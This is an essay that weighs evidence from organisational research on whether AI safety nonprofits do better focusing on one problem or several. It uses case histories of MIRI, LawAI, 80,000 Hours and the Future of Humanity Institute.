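Much of AI research moves fast, so the same reasoning favours specialists for work such as testing the newest models. Other subjects that AI nonprofits study, such as liability law or treaty design, change more slowly. On these subjects, someone who also knows how governments regulate aviation or nuclear power may have more to offer than someone who has only studied AI.

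The study compared people, so it is stronger evidence for specialised staff than for specialised organisations. That distinction matters less in smaller organisations. If five people each cover a different fast-moving subject, none of them has a colleague who can check their work or take over when they leave.

The mathematicians were also less broad than many nonprofits. The broadest mathematician in the sample scored 0.53, slightly less than someone would score by dividing their work evenly among five subjects. If the AI Now Institute divided its effort evenly among its eleven research areas, it would score 0.70. Some of the study's generalists resemble a focused organisation that works on two closely related problems.

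Finally, the Soviet results added to what specialists already knew. Teodoridis and colleagues warn that specialists may lose their advantage when a discovery overturns the foundations of their subject. AI changes in both ways. A new technique for finding flaws in a model helps people who already test models, but a new kind of AI system could make their tests useless. When that happens, an organisation that specialises in a problem, such as loss of control, can switch methods more easily than one that specialises in a single method.

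### Which organisations survive

Sociologists in a field called organisational ecology treat organisations somewhat like species and study which kinds survive in which conditions. An organisation's "niche" is the range of resources it can live on, such as customers or donors. Michael Hannan and John Freeman proposed in 1977 that uncertain, unstable environments favour generalists, while stable ones favour specialists. They offered no data to support this, according to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *The population ecology of organizations*.

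The proposal and the result for mathematicians concern different kinds of change, though they look like opposites. The Soviet collapse gave specialists new material in their own subject, while Hannan and Freeman were thinking of changes that can take away what a specialist depends on.

Freeman and Hannan later added that the length of each change matters as well as its size. According to *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (Singh and Lumsden, 1990), when swings are large relative to what an organisation can tolerate, specialists should survive better if the swings are short and frequent, because they can wait out a brief bad spell. If the swings are long, generalists should survive better, but only when conditions vary a lot.

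Suppose a campaign group keeps six months of costs in reserve and raises almost nothing when the public loses interest in its issue. It could survive a year in which good and bad months alternate, but it would close during a two-year slump. A group with several issues may raise less in the good months and still outlast the slump.

Freeman and Hannan tested the theory on restaurants in 18 Californian cities. They counted restaurants with short menus of one type of food as specialists. AcaWiki's *Niche width and the dynamics of organizational populations* describes the support for the theory as strong for long swings and weak for short ones. For an AI nonprofit, a few weeks of bad press would be a short swing, while a hostile government or the loss of a main funder could last for years. Larger reserves also protect against a long slump, without the cost of starting a second programme.

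A critic named Herriott argued that when swings are large and long, the theory actually predicts a third arrangement, a generalist made up of specialist units. Singh and Lumsden report that Freeman and Hannan replied that restaurants are too simple for this arrangement, but multinational conglomerates are not. A nonprofit with three separate expert teams would be closer to the conglomerate, although it would need enough money to staff each team properly.

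Survival also depends on competitors. The sociologist Glenn Carroll's theory of resource partitioning covers markets where large size brings big savings. It predicts that when many generalists compete, some get pushed out of the centre of the market and use their size to beat the specialists at its edges. Specialists have more room once a few large generalists dominate the centre and leave the edges to them. Small craft breweries, for instance, spread after a handful of companies had come to dominate American beer.

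Research on other industries fits this account. Swaminathan's *Resource Partitioning and the Evolution of Specialist Organizations* examines American wineries from 1941 to 1990 and finds that crowding among generalists created openings for specialists, but that specialists suffered when they departed from the identity expected of their type. In *Dynamics of niche width and resource partitioning*, a study of car makers in France, Germany and Britain, Dobrev, Kim and Hannan argue that broad firms spread their risks and gain economies of scale but also face intense competition.

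Carroll and Kovács, in *Niche width and scale in organizational competition*, used a computational model to explore what happens when focus and size both bring large advantages. Organisations then have to be either focused or large to survive. A small nonprofit with many programmes gets neither advantage. The worked example gave a similar result, since the small organisation did best with one problem and the large one with two.

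Protest groups are closer to AI nonprofits than wineries are. *Competition and Resource Partitioning in Three Social Movement Industries* (2008) studied organisations in the peace, women's and environmental movements. According to AcaWiki's summary, King and Soule used records of every protest the New York Times reported between 1960 and 1986, limited to groups active in New York State. They measured how specialised each group was in its goals and, separately, in its tactics.

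Groups with narrow goals or narrow tactics were less likely to survive, except in movements that a few organisations dominated. Carroll's theory predicts this exception. The finding is a reason to doubt that narrow groups are safer, but it doesn't translate directly into advice for AI nonprofits, many of which never protest. ControlAI has one goal and many tactics, so it would count as specialised on only one of the two measures. A few donors provide much of the money for AI safety, but King and Soule's exception concerns dominance by a few organisations.

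Survival is also a poor measure of success. A campaign group may close because it has won, and a group that takes on whatever donors will pay for may last for decades without achieving much. Still, closing early breaks up a team, so the risk King and Soule found is a drawback of specialising.

### Large nonprofits and their funding

People sometimes cite research on how nonprofits grow as evidence for focus. Foster and Fine (2007), in *How Nonprofits Get Really Big*, looked for American nonprofits founded since 1970 that had reached $50 million in annual revenue by 2003. Leaving out hospitals and colleges, they found 144, out of more than 200,000 that had opened in that time. About 90% of the 110 with good financial data had one dominant type of funding, such as government money or corporate gifts. On average, that type supplied just over 90% of the organisation's funds.

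This concerns where the money comes from, not how many problems an organisation works on. An AI nonprofit could run ten programmes on foundation grants alone, or work on one problem with money from governments, companies and the public. Even the large nonprofits seldom depended on a single payer. Youth Villages, which helps troubled young people, got more than 90% of its money from state governments, but it held contracts with several departments in several states.

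Foster and Fine also studied only organisations that had grown. Without a similar sample of organisations that stayed small or closed, nobody can tell whether having a dominant type of funding helped. Many failed nonprofits may also have had one, and some may have failed because they lost it.

Few AI nonprofits resemble this group. Foundations were the main funders of only two of the 144, and less than 5% had advocacy as their central activity. Earlier research by Foster and Fine's consulting firm, the Bridgespan Group, found that small nonprofits in youth services and environmental advocacy usually had a mix of funding. That mix widened until the youth services groups reached about $3 million and the environmental groups about $10 million, and then it narrowed.

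Growth also had drawbacks. Most of the large nonprofits that Foster and Fine studied said their main source of funding restricted their programmes or operations. Population Services International, a health charity, sometimes did unwanted work to satisfy funders. It called this work "mush" if it was outside its mission and "yuck" if it was within the mission but inefficient.

### Mission drift

An organisation that takes on enough work outside its stated purpose may end up with a different one. This gradual change, called mission drift, often happens as organisations follow funding. Jonker and Meehan (2008) argue in *Curbing Mission Creep* that it can stretch nonprofits too thin to use their resources effectively.

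Their example of how to avoid it is the Rural Development Institute, a Seattle nonprofit that helps the rural poor gain legal rights to land. In 1998, a contractor offered the institute a fully funded project on urban land rights in the former Soviet Union. The institute knew Russian land law well, and its grant there was about to run out, but it turned the project down because the work was neither rural nor aimed specifically at the poor.

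A year later, its managers considered working in India, where 62 million rural households had little or no land. They had no money set aside for India, and some staff feared for their jobs. But the managers believed they had reached diminishing returns in the former Soviet Union, so they went ahead. Their usual approach was to give each family two or three acres, which in India would have meant redistributing at least a fifth of the country's land. After research in villages, they recommended plots of a tenth of an acre. These cost less than $100 per family, compared with about $2,000 for a two-acre farm.

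In 1999, the institute also handed over the last stage of land reform in Kyrgyzstan because other agencies could do that work just as well. Its comparative advantage was in research, legal design and persuading governments. The institute could therefore make large changes to where and how it worked while staying focused on one problem.

By the end of 2006, the institute had helped poor rural people take ownership of some 270 million acres, and its annual budget was just over $2 million. That is impressive, but nobody knows what the urban project would have achieved. Jonker and Meehan chose a successful organisation and relied heavily on its leaders' accounts, and Jonker directs a prize that the institute's founder had won. An article like this would probably not include a nonprofit that refused a large grant on principle and then ran out of money.

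Jonker and Meehan's later article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, *Mission Matters Most*, mostly blames funders for mission drift. It reports that nearly 1,000 Stanford business students examined nonprofits' mission statements over 16 years. Each year, at least 75% of the students found the statement they examined unclear and broader than even a large organisation could easily carry out. This shows that vague missions are common, but the students didn't measure whether organisations with them achieved less.

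One of the article's examples suggests that a broad organisation can do well. The Afghan Institute of Learning had a mission statement half a page long and provided both education and health care, each of which could occupy a separate organisation. It had reached 11 million people in 17 years. Its founder, Sakena Yacoobi, turned down a multi-million-dollar grant for work outside its mission when its whole budget was $3 million. Breadth is therefore different from drift, which can also happen to a focused organisation if it swaps its one problem for whichever one donors currently prefer.

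Some mission drift may be useful. The National Center for Family Philanthropy's *A Little Mission Creep Can Be a Good Thing* argues that funders who insist on existing evidence will miss new ideas, which don't have any yet. But that argument is about donors, who can try something new with one small grant. A nonprofit has to hire people and may find it hard to let them go if the idea fails.

*Niche width revisited*, by Sorenson, McEvily and colleagues, separates the value of being broad from the risk of becoming broad. A firm usually becomes broad by repeatedly entering new markets, and each entry forces risky changes. The paper's data, which included machine tool manufacturers, showed that this habit put generalists at a disadvantage even though a broad position was valuable in itself. If the same is true of nonprofits, a focused nonprofit has more reason to avoid opening two more programmes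 than a nonprofit that already runs three well has to close two.

### Companies and the selection problem

Companies that operate in several industries tend to have a lower market value than similar companies that operate in one, a gap economists call the diversification discount. The obvious explanation is that spreading into several industries wastes money.

Campa and Kedia (2002), in *Explaining the Diversification Discount*, offered a different explanation. The features that lead companies to diversify may also lower their value. A company in a declining industry, for example, may look for another business because its first one is failing, and investors would have valued it less even if it had not diversified.

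Simple comparisons of broad and focused organisations can mislead because organisations that choose to be broad already differ from those that choose to be focused. This is known as the selection problem. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 100 nonprofits. Sixty are strong and do 10 units of good each, and 40 are weak and do 6 each. The number of problems they work on makes no difference. The weak ones are more likely to chase grants, so 30 of them become broad, compared with 10 of the strong ones. The broad organisations then average 7.0 units and the focused ones 9.3. An observer might wrongly conclude that breadth reduced the good that broad organisations did by a quarter.

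In a 1999 working paper, Campa and Kedia used data on American companies' lines of business from 1978 to 1996 and applied three statistical methods to account for companies' choice to diversify. With each method the discount on diversified companies shrank, and sometimes it turned into a premium.

Villalonga (2004) reached a similar result by matching. This means estimating how likely each company was to diversify, given its characteristics, and then comparing diversified companies with specialised ones that had been about equally likely to do so. In the invented example, matching would compare strong nonprofits with strong ones and weak with weak, so the false gap would disappear. Villalonga used three methods, two of them based on matching, and the discount disappeared with all three. In an earlier version, *Does Diversification Cause the “Diversification Discount”?*, it disappeared or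 became a premium.

A raw comparison can make breadth look harmful when it isn't, and that warning applies to AI nonprofits too. But these results don't show that AI nonprofits should be broad. A company's market value reflects the profits investors expect, and nonprofits have no equivalent. Matching also accounts only for differences researchers can observe, so it would miss an unusually good director unless the data somehow recorded the director's ability.

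A raw comparison can also make breadth look more useful than it is. Before 1989, the generalist mathematicians had published about one more paper each than the specialists, and their work had received more citations. That may be only because people who write many papers have more chances to publish in a second subfield. Similarly, a successful nonprofit may become broad because donors keep offering it money for new projects.

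Organisations that narrow their work also differ from others to begin with. Campa and Kedia's working paper also reports a positive correlation between a company's value and its choice to cut back to fewer industries. If AI nonprofits are similar, some of those that do well after narrowing would have done well anyway. A nonprofit with loyal donors can afford to close a programme and lose its grant, while a weaker one may have to keep the programme open.

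Comparing one organisation before and after it narrows removes some of these differences but creates others. Organisations often narrow after a bad year, and a better year tends to follow an unusually bad one whatever they do. They may also appoint a new director at the same time. In AI, public interest and funding rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT, so almost any group that narrowed shortly before then would probably have grown anyway.

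There are too few AI nonprofits to match them the way economists match companies. The next best evidence would come from organisations that narrowed for reasons unrelated to their performance, for instance because a funder left the field and one programme lost its grant. If such an organisation then did better on its remaining problem than similar groups that had kept all their programmes, that would be stronger evidence that focus helps than the success of an organisation that chose when to narrow.

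## What happened when AI organisations narrowed their work?

MIRI, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) and 80,000 Hours have each narrowed their work and published their reasons. All three chose when to narrow, so the selection problem applies to them. But their histories show what an organisation gives up by narrowing, and we can use them to make some guesses about which later successes and failures it caused.

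### MIRI's bet on research

When it was called the Singularity Institute, MIRI studied the risks of smarter-than-human AI, trained people to reason and make decisions better, and ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that introduced thousands of people to the institute's concerns. By 2013 only the research remained. MIRI (2013) explains that the training became a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and that Singularity University, a Silicon Valley education company, acquired the Summit.

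MIRI's managers then spent dozens of hours planning, consulted more than 20 outsiders and cut back on public outreach. They doubted that more outreach would add much, and they thought others were better placed to do it. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a new centre at Cambridge had begun to speak publicly about the same danger, and both had more prestige than MIRI.

MIRI narrowed its research too. Some of its papers explained existing ideas, but Bostrom was about to publish a book that would do much of that. Other papers covered strategy, such as how AI might develop and what people could do about it. MIRI thought this work was valuable but hard to buy, because very few people could do it well. It saw its comparative advantage in "Friendly AI", the problem of building an AI that improves itself and still keeps humane values. Yudkowsky had done more than anyone on the technical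 side of that problem.

Within Friendly AI, MIRI preferred questions it could state mathematically. Mathematicians can work on such questions without sharing any of MIRI's views about the future. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it.

After four people at a November 2012 workshop produced a new probabilistic logic, MIRI planned more workshops, at about $5,000 each, before deciding whether to hire mathematicians. This was a sensible, inexpensive way to test whether workshops produced good mathematics, but it did not test whether the mathematics would make AI safer.

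### From research to policy

For the next few years, MIRI worked mainly on the theory of how an idealised agent should reason. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to a new research programme with much more engineering. Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote in December 2020 that the new programme had largely failed, and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as MIRI's main work.

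MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. Its annual spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest, to $5.4 million in 2022, according to MIRI (2025). Large donations in 2020 and 2021 gave it time to search.

Then the public began to take an interest in AI. In March 2023, TIME published an article in which Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large new training runs, and it was the most visited page on the magazine's site for a week. At a Senate forum that year, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking participants how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI's leaders had not expected politicians to be so receptive. They had also lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and most of MIRI's researchers expected AGI within ten years.

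MIRI therefore made policy its top priority in 2023, followed by public communication to support it, and then research. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, thought that policy work was very unlikely to prevent a catastrophe but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to. One colleague disagreed in print, arguing that research was still MIRI's comparative advantage in the longer run and that regulators and government advisers lacked well-grounded technical arguments.

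MIRI needed new people for the new work. In *April 2024 Newsletter*, Stewart (2024) described a growing communications team, which he had just joined, and a new team for technical research on AI governance. By the end of 2025, MIRI had about seven full-time communications staff and did only a little alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). By then, Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, and the governance team had drafted an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence.

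MIRI continued in the same direction in 2026. Its *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis, and reported that the governance team would present six papers at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference. In October, MIRI updated a memo that collects Chinese government statements supporting global AI governance. MIRI reports that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, but considers it too early to judge the book's effect with confidence.

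### Did focus fail, or only this focus?

MIRI's history is only weak evidence against focusing on few problems. It concentrated on research for about ten years, judged its largest effort a failure and returned to the outreach it had dropped. But it worked on the same problem throughout. In 2013 it mainly cut the number of kinds of work it did, and what later failed was a method it used to work on that problem.

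Soares gave up on the 2017 programme, not the mathematics of 2013. MIRI judged that the rest of the field had also made little progress on the hardest parts of the problem, despite having many more people and a wider range of methods. If the technical problem was too hard for anyone to solve in time, MIRI would have failed to solve it even if it had kept running a conference.

The decision to drop outreach is easier to criticise, because MIRI's leaders later came to place most hope in outreach. But ChatGPT had made outreach more effective in a way that ten more Singularity Summits probably would not have. By then, MIRI could offer politicians and journalists, among other things, two people who had thought about the problem for many years.

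Narrowing its work slowed MIRI's later turn to the public somewhat. It was still hiring communications staff in 2024, more than three years after Soares's verdict. Suppose MIRI had kept a small outreach programme from 2013 at $300,000 a year, an invented figure. Over ten years, the programme would have cost $3 million, or about five months of MIRI's spending at its 2025 level. That might have been worth the money if it had let MIRI turn to the public a year sooner, but not if it had saved only a few weeks.

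### LawAI's choice of AI

LawAI went from several cause areas to one. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* traces the organisation to the Legal Priorities Project, which Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez launched at Harvard Law School in 2019 with help from two colleagues. The project was meant to find out which areas of legal research would do the most good. Its members studied subjects from pandemic preparedness to the design of institutions and became convinced that AI was the most important. They also saw that few people were doing rigorous legal research on it.

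Those two factors set the marginal return in the worked example. LawAI's choice is also easier to defend than most decisions to narrow, because the project existed to make that comparison. The staff could also keep using their main skill. A lawyer who has studied emergency powers in a pandemic has less to learn than a mathematician who becomes a press officer.

AI is still a very large subject for lawyers. One team at LawAI works on American law and policy. Another works on European law, mainly general-purpose AI models and the enforcement of the EU's AI Act. A third does foundational research on ideas such as "law-following AI", meaning AI systems built to obey the law. LawAI also runs fellowships to train other researchers. Some of these subjects could support an organisation of their own, so LawAI is still broader than METR, though it is narrower than it used to be.

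LawAI says its American team has been central to key debates in AI policy and its European team has significantly shaped how the EU implements its rules. It also says former fellows have taken senior roles in the US government, the EU's AI Office and leading AI companies. These claims come from a page that also invites people to join LawAI. Even if they are accurate, they don't show what the same lawyers would have achieved by working on pandemics.

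Growth in LawAI's staff or budget would be weak evidence too, because the whole field was growing. If a group's budget tripled while the money in its field quadrupled, its share of that money would fall by a quarter. Demand for AI lawyers has also risen for reasons unrelated to how anyone organised their work. For example, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years after the Legal Priorities Project began.

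The fairest comparison for LawAI is the AI team that the Legal Priorities Project would have had if it had kept several subjects and let that team grow with demand. The team would have had less of its director's attention and perhaps lost some recruits who wanted to join an AI institute, but it would still have had the AI Act to work on. The benefit of narrowing is the difference between LawAI and that team, which is probably a good deal smaller than the difference between LawAI today and the project in 2019.

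### 80,000 Hours turns to AGI

80,000 Hours had more to give up than LawAI, because it already had a large audience for its advice on many causes. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but in 2024 only about 12 of the 38 episodes on its main podcast feed focused on AI. In March 2025, it announced that it would put its new effort into helping people work on a safe transition to AGI.

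80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) argues that AGI could plausibly arrive soon, that people can influence it most before laws and norms are in place, and that 80,000 Hours can help more people do so. The organisation also shifted its focus because it didn't have enough writers and researchers to cover AI safety well.

Staff at 80,000 Hours now ask of any new work, "How much does this work help make AI go better?", rather than how closely it relates to AI. Biosecurity work can qualify because AI may make biological weapons easier to build. A general careers book could also qualify if it brings in readers who later work on AI, and 80,000 Hours went ahead with one.

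It stopped writing new articles on topics unrelated to AGI, though its old ones stayed online, and it nearly stopped researching careers in other cause areas. It also did less to build up effective altruism, the movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. The podcast team planned to devote about 80% of its episodes to AI over the next two years. The job board kept listing jobs unrelated to AI but set a higher bar for them.

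80,000 Hours treated its programmes differently because covering other problems took more away from AI work in some programmes than in others. Listing a job in global health takes little away from listing jobs in AI, but a writer who spends a month on an article about global health can't spend that month on AI. This seems better than cutting every programme equally, since it mostly removes work that competes with AI work for staff.

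The job board narrowed further in July 2026, this time because its manager believed that experienced people would do much more good by working on AI. 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that the board would no longer list mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare or climate change. The board kept junior jobs in those areas, mostly because they teach skills that people could later use in AI.

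### Dependence on a forecast

In its original announcement, 80,000 Hours called AGI "by 2030" plausible. It kept that wording on its website until January 2026, when it changed it to "within the next decade". In a footnote, it explains that it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, and gives neither period a probability above 50%.

Critics had worried that the whole strategy depended on a forecast of when AGI would arrive. The forecast date then slipped by several years, and the strategy stayed the same. Keeping it was reasonable, because a career lasts about forty years and AGI in 2033 would matter to a student's choices almost as much as AGI in 2029. But a later date should change the career advice within AI, because it leaves more time for training and for work that takes longer to produce results.

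Some of the forecasting evidence was poor. 80,000 Hours (2025) cited a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when AGI would arrive. A commenter pointed out that an AI system could meet the question's criteria by passing tests of coding and general knowledge, assembling a model car and imitating a person. None of these tasks required working for days or weeks. Niel Bowerman, the chief executive of 80,000 Hours, agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy for AGI. He said he had included it to show how far people's forecasts had moved.

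Another commenter asked what would happen to the reputation of 80,000 Hours if AI levelled off at an impressive but unremarkable standard. Arden Koehler, who runs its website, replied that its reputation might well suffer, but that the world would probably be better off. By mid-2026, 80,000 Hours was reporting that AI had advanced faster than its job board's manager had expected, and that a plateau now seemed very unlikely.

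### Newcomers and trust

Objections to the shift that concern newcomers don't depend on when AGI arrives. 80,000 Hours (2025) reports that 59% of respondents to the 2024 survey of the effective altruism community named the organisation as important in getting them involved, more than named anything else. A critic of the shift cited another survey finding that about 30% of people in the movement would not have joined if it hadn't focused on the cause they cared about most.

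The manager of the French translation of 80,000 Hours' career guide said he had found the site while looking for ways to do good with his career, and was sure he would have skipped a site about AI. He later came to see threats to human survival as a top priority, and he gave the largest part of his donations to AI the year before the shift.

Staff accepted much of this. One of them, Chana Messinger, called the change "definitely a hit" to the supply of newcomers but thought it worthwhile. Koehler hoped the new focus would attract other people, such as older professionals and those who respond to urgency. She also said, fairly, that getting people into effective altruism had never been one of the organisation's targets, though that doesn't reduce the loss.

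The loss could also harm the work on AI. 80,000 Hours searches for candidates on behalf of employers, and in August 2026 it reported that about half of the people who got those jobs had never been in its database (80,000 Hours, 2026). That gives it good reason to keep reaching people it doesn't already know.

The complaints about trust came partly from students. Organisers at the University of Chicago had been sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for advice on any cause. One organiser expected to stop, and another commenter said that sending people there now felt like "a bit of a bait and switch". Someone replied that if the advisers already had strong views about AI, it was more honest to say so than to look open to everything. That seems right, because the problem came from the advisers' views, which they held before the announcement made them visible.

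Several people proposed a separate organisation or brand for AI, so that 80,000 Hours could continue its broader advice with the name and search rankings it had built up over thirteen years. Staff replied that a new brand would take time they didn't think they had, and that their main website should reflect what they believed. One new brand did grow quickly, which partly undercuts the point about time. In July 2025 the video team launched a YouTube channel under a different name, AI in Context, and by September it had over 150,000 subscribers, more than three times as many as the main 80,000 Hours channel. A website that relies on search traffic might have grown more slowly.

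One commenter argued that someone should give careers advice across all causes, that 80,000 Hours was the best organisation to do it, and that it therefore should. Another replied with the same argument, but replaced "all causes" with "AI risk". The two conclusions conflict, so the choice depends on comparative advantage, and specifically on which gap another organisation could fill sooner. 80,000 Hours was unusually well known as a general adviser, which favours breadth, but it also had staff who could expand AI advice at once.

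Probably Good, a smaller careers group that covers many causes, has since filled part of the gap. In the eighteen months or so after receiving a large grant in late 2024, it says it helped more than 85 people move into careers that do a lot of good, 17 times as many as in its previous evaluation period. The grant came before 80,000 Hours announced its shift, so the shift can't have prompted it. But Probably Good was already growing when 80,000 Hours narrowed its work, which makes the decision to narrow look better than it would have if no other group had been offering general advice.

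### What followed the shift

80,000 Hours publishes figures, so its results are easier to follow than those of MIRI or LawAI. From 2022 to 2024, its staff grew by 53% and its costs by 56%, but the hours people spent with its content rose by only 30%. By September 2025, engagement for the year was already more than double the 2024 total.

Most of that increase came from video. A 34-minute film about *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, had 5.1 million views by September. But 80,000 Hours had decided to start a video programme in mid-2024, and its podcast had switched to releasing video interviews late that year, both before the announcement. The narrowing may have helped by giving the new team one subject, though 80,000 Hours could have made the same film without it.

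The programme that finds candidates for employers also completed 100 searches in the second quarter of 2025, more than double its previous quarterly record of 47. With language models, some searches that had taken staff two to five hours took as little as five minutes. An organisation with many causes could have used the same models, although 80,000 Hours says that the shift included a deliberate push for automation and that energy among its staff rose.

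Some of the disappointing results have other causes too. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) attributes slower growth in newsletter subscribers and a fall in website visits in late 2025 mainly to lower spending on marketing. The organisation had cut that spending after an analysis found that its advertisements weren't attracting promising users cheaply enough. The job board missed its targets for clicks because the team was busy with a new product.

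The job board's effect on hiring is harder to interpret. 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 new placements. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, the board had supplied about a fifth of the top candidates. The typical satisfaction score stayed at 8 out of 10, but the number of weaker applicants had grown since 2024. A focus on AI might have brought in more people without the right skills, but so might the growing popularity of AI jobs.

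When 80,000 Hours narrowed its job board again in 2026, it cited users' behaviour as evidence that few would miss the other jobs. Since the first shift, about 88% of users had clicked only or mostly on jobs related to advanced AI, and 8% only or mostly on other jobs. But the board had spent that time promoting AI jobs and listing fewer of the others, so these figures may leave out people who wanted to work in global health and had stopped visiting.

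80,000 Hours warned that its 2025 review was more positive than it would otherwise have been, because it was brief and setbacks are harder to write about clearly. 80,000 Hours' *Organisational reviews* shows that shorter half-yearly updates have since replaced the in-depth reviews. Koehler (2026) listed eight open positions in May 2026, when the organisation had a staff of 50, so it is growing. It is still unknown whether it helps more people into useful work per dollar than it would if it worked on several causes.

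### Exploration, handover and reversal

All three organisations knew something about the alternatives before they narrowed their work. MIRI had run its conference and training for years and had tried a mathematics workshop. The Legal Priorities Project had studied other subjects, and 80,000 Hours had ranked AI first for nine years while still covering other problems. This experience made it less likely that they chose a problem out of passing enthusiasm. But it can't have told them much about future developments, which MIRI failed to anticipate.

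The organisations differed more in what happened to the work they dropped. MIRI handed its training and its conference to organisations that would run them, so little stopped at once. 80,000 Hours directed people to Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, and worked with other job boards so that they could keep helping the employers it had supported. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the wider movement, said it would keep promoting the movement's general principles and saw a chance to fill some of the gaps. But nobody was ready to give careers advice on nuclear weapons or biosecurity unconnected with AI, and 80,000 Hours could only suggest that someone start an organisation to provide it. LawAI's history of itself mentions no successor for its work on pandemics or institutions.

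None of the three organisations set a public condition for reversing its decision. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called untanglerfish asked 80,000 Hours to commit in advance to returning to its broader focus if, for example, investment in AI fell below a stated amount or AI models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had already promised in its announcement to look for signs that the strategy was going wrong. In the strategy it published in May, 80,000 Hours (2026) says its activities would change if AI were no longer the most pressing problem, but it gives no measure for deciding when that has happened.

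A fixed condition could force a team to abandon a good plan because of a number it chose five years earlier, and benchmarks can be poor measures of what matters, as the argument over the Metaculus question showed. A condition that only prompts a formal review would avoid most of these problems. It would also make it harder for managers to explain away bad news one piece at a time, which is a risk once an organisation has hired staff and built its reputation around one problem.

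Both of the conditions untanglerfish suggested concern a slowdown in AI, which now looks unlikely. A condition based on too many people competing for the same work would be at least as useful. 80,000 Hours justifies its focus partly by saying that only a few thousand people work on the risks of advanced AI. If that number grew tenfold, the logarithmic returns in the worked example imply that one more recruit would add about a tenth as much as before. 80,000 Hours is trying to increase that number, so the more it succeeds, the sooner it should reconsider the other causes.

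## How have AI organisations with several problems fared?

An organisation that works only on AI may be slow to notice when another problem deserves more of its money. One that works on several problems should notice sooner, but it has to staff them all. Four organisations have tried to cover several problems, each in a different way. All four lasted long enough to become well known, so the selection problem applies to them too.

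### The chapter that outgrew its book

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005 with three years of funding. It began with three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and its first large project, which the European Union paid for, was about the ethics of improving people's mental abilities. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that AI was already among the risks that most worried members, but it wasn't yet a core part of their research.

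In 2009, Bostrom began a book about existential risks, meaning dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The chapter on AI grew into a research project and then a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. The institute held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Meanwhile, it wound down most of its work on human enhancement, because existential risk and AI seemed more urgent and the academic debate about enhancement had settled into fixed positions.

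The institute could make this switch cheaply because it already covered several problems. Its members were comparing AI with pandemics, nuclear war and nanotechnology, so nobody had to found an organisation to find out whether AI deserved more attention. The institute's main grant was £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or about £200,000 a year, and only part of it went to AI. In effect, though nobody planned it, the institute ran the kind of small trial that proved worthwhile in the worked example.

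But MIRI, a focused organisation, had noticed the danger first, and Yudkowsky spoke at the Oxford institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophes. Campos and Schiff write that *Superintelligence* drew largely on ideas from members of both organisations. The Oxford institute could also compare AI with other dangers, which may have persuaded readers who would have expected an AI institute to say that AI mattered most.

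The Future of Humanity Institute's move into AI governance is better evidence that working on several problems can help an organisation find important ones early. By 2017, its members had concluded that a technical solution might not be enough, because getting people to develop and use AI safely was a separate problem. Allan Dafoe joined that year to set up a governance programme, which grew into the institute's largest team. By comparison, MIRI didn't make policy its top priority until 2023.

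Exploration also had drawbacks, which are easy to forget once one topic has succeeded. The reinsurance company Amlin supplied about a fifth of the institute's funding between 2005 and 2016. In return, researchers studied whether insurers relying on the same catastrophe models could fail together. They produced a scoring system for this risk, but Sandberg says the project was "not a natural fit", and the institute later handed it to another group.

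Some of the early breadth came from a shortage of money. Sandberg mentions concern at the time about a "lack of clear focus" and quotes an explanation that blamed academic grants for forcing researchers to do less relevant work. Such breadth is closer to mission drift than to exploration. An estimate of the value of exploration should exclude it but include freely chosen topics that led nowhere.

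The institute's contracts also helped it change direction. Most ran for two or three years, and the institute offered perhaps 30% of the people it hired a longer stay. Sandberg presents this as a way to take chances on unusual people, but it also meant the institute rarely had to keep paying people to work on a topic it had finished with. A nonprofit with permanent staff would make the same changes more slowly and painfully.

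### Ideas that moved between subjects

A broad organisation may also do better work on each problem because ideas from one help with another. Researchers at the Oxford institute, for example, pointed out that people can't observe a past catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing, so the historical record makes some disasters look rarer than they are. They applied this reasoning to natural extinction risks, nuclear war and the search for alien civilisations. They also applied general work on information hazards (true information that can cause harm) to biotechnology. The institute's AI governance researchers studied early attempts to control nuclear weapons.

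The "unilateralist's curse" applies to any action that one group can take alone but that affects everyone, such as publishing dangerous research. Suppose ten well-meaning laboratories could each publish a result that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The risk grows as more groups become able to act, even if none becomes more careless. The same reasoning applies to engineered viruses, changes to the climate and AI.

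A focused organisation can borrow these ideas by reading about them, just as the mathematicians who stuck to one subfield could read work from another, but it lacks the daily contact the institute's members had. They shared whiteboards and argued over lunch, and Sandberg says they often found job applicants too narrow and uninterested in connecting their research with other people's. Nobody has measured how much sooner ideas spread through such contact.

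The usual worry about breadth is that staff know too little about each subject. Campos and Schiff report a criticism that only a minority of members of the Oxford institute and MIRI had backgrounds in technical AI research, so the two organisations' concepts might not fit real AI systems. Breadth can't fully explain this, because MIRI had the same weakness and studied only AI. Some of the Oxford institute's researchers also did practical work. Jan Leike, for example, later helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training language models on people's judgements of their answers.

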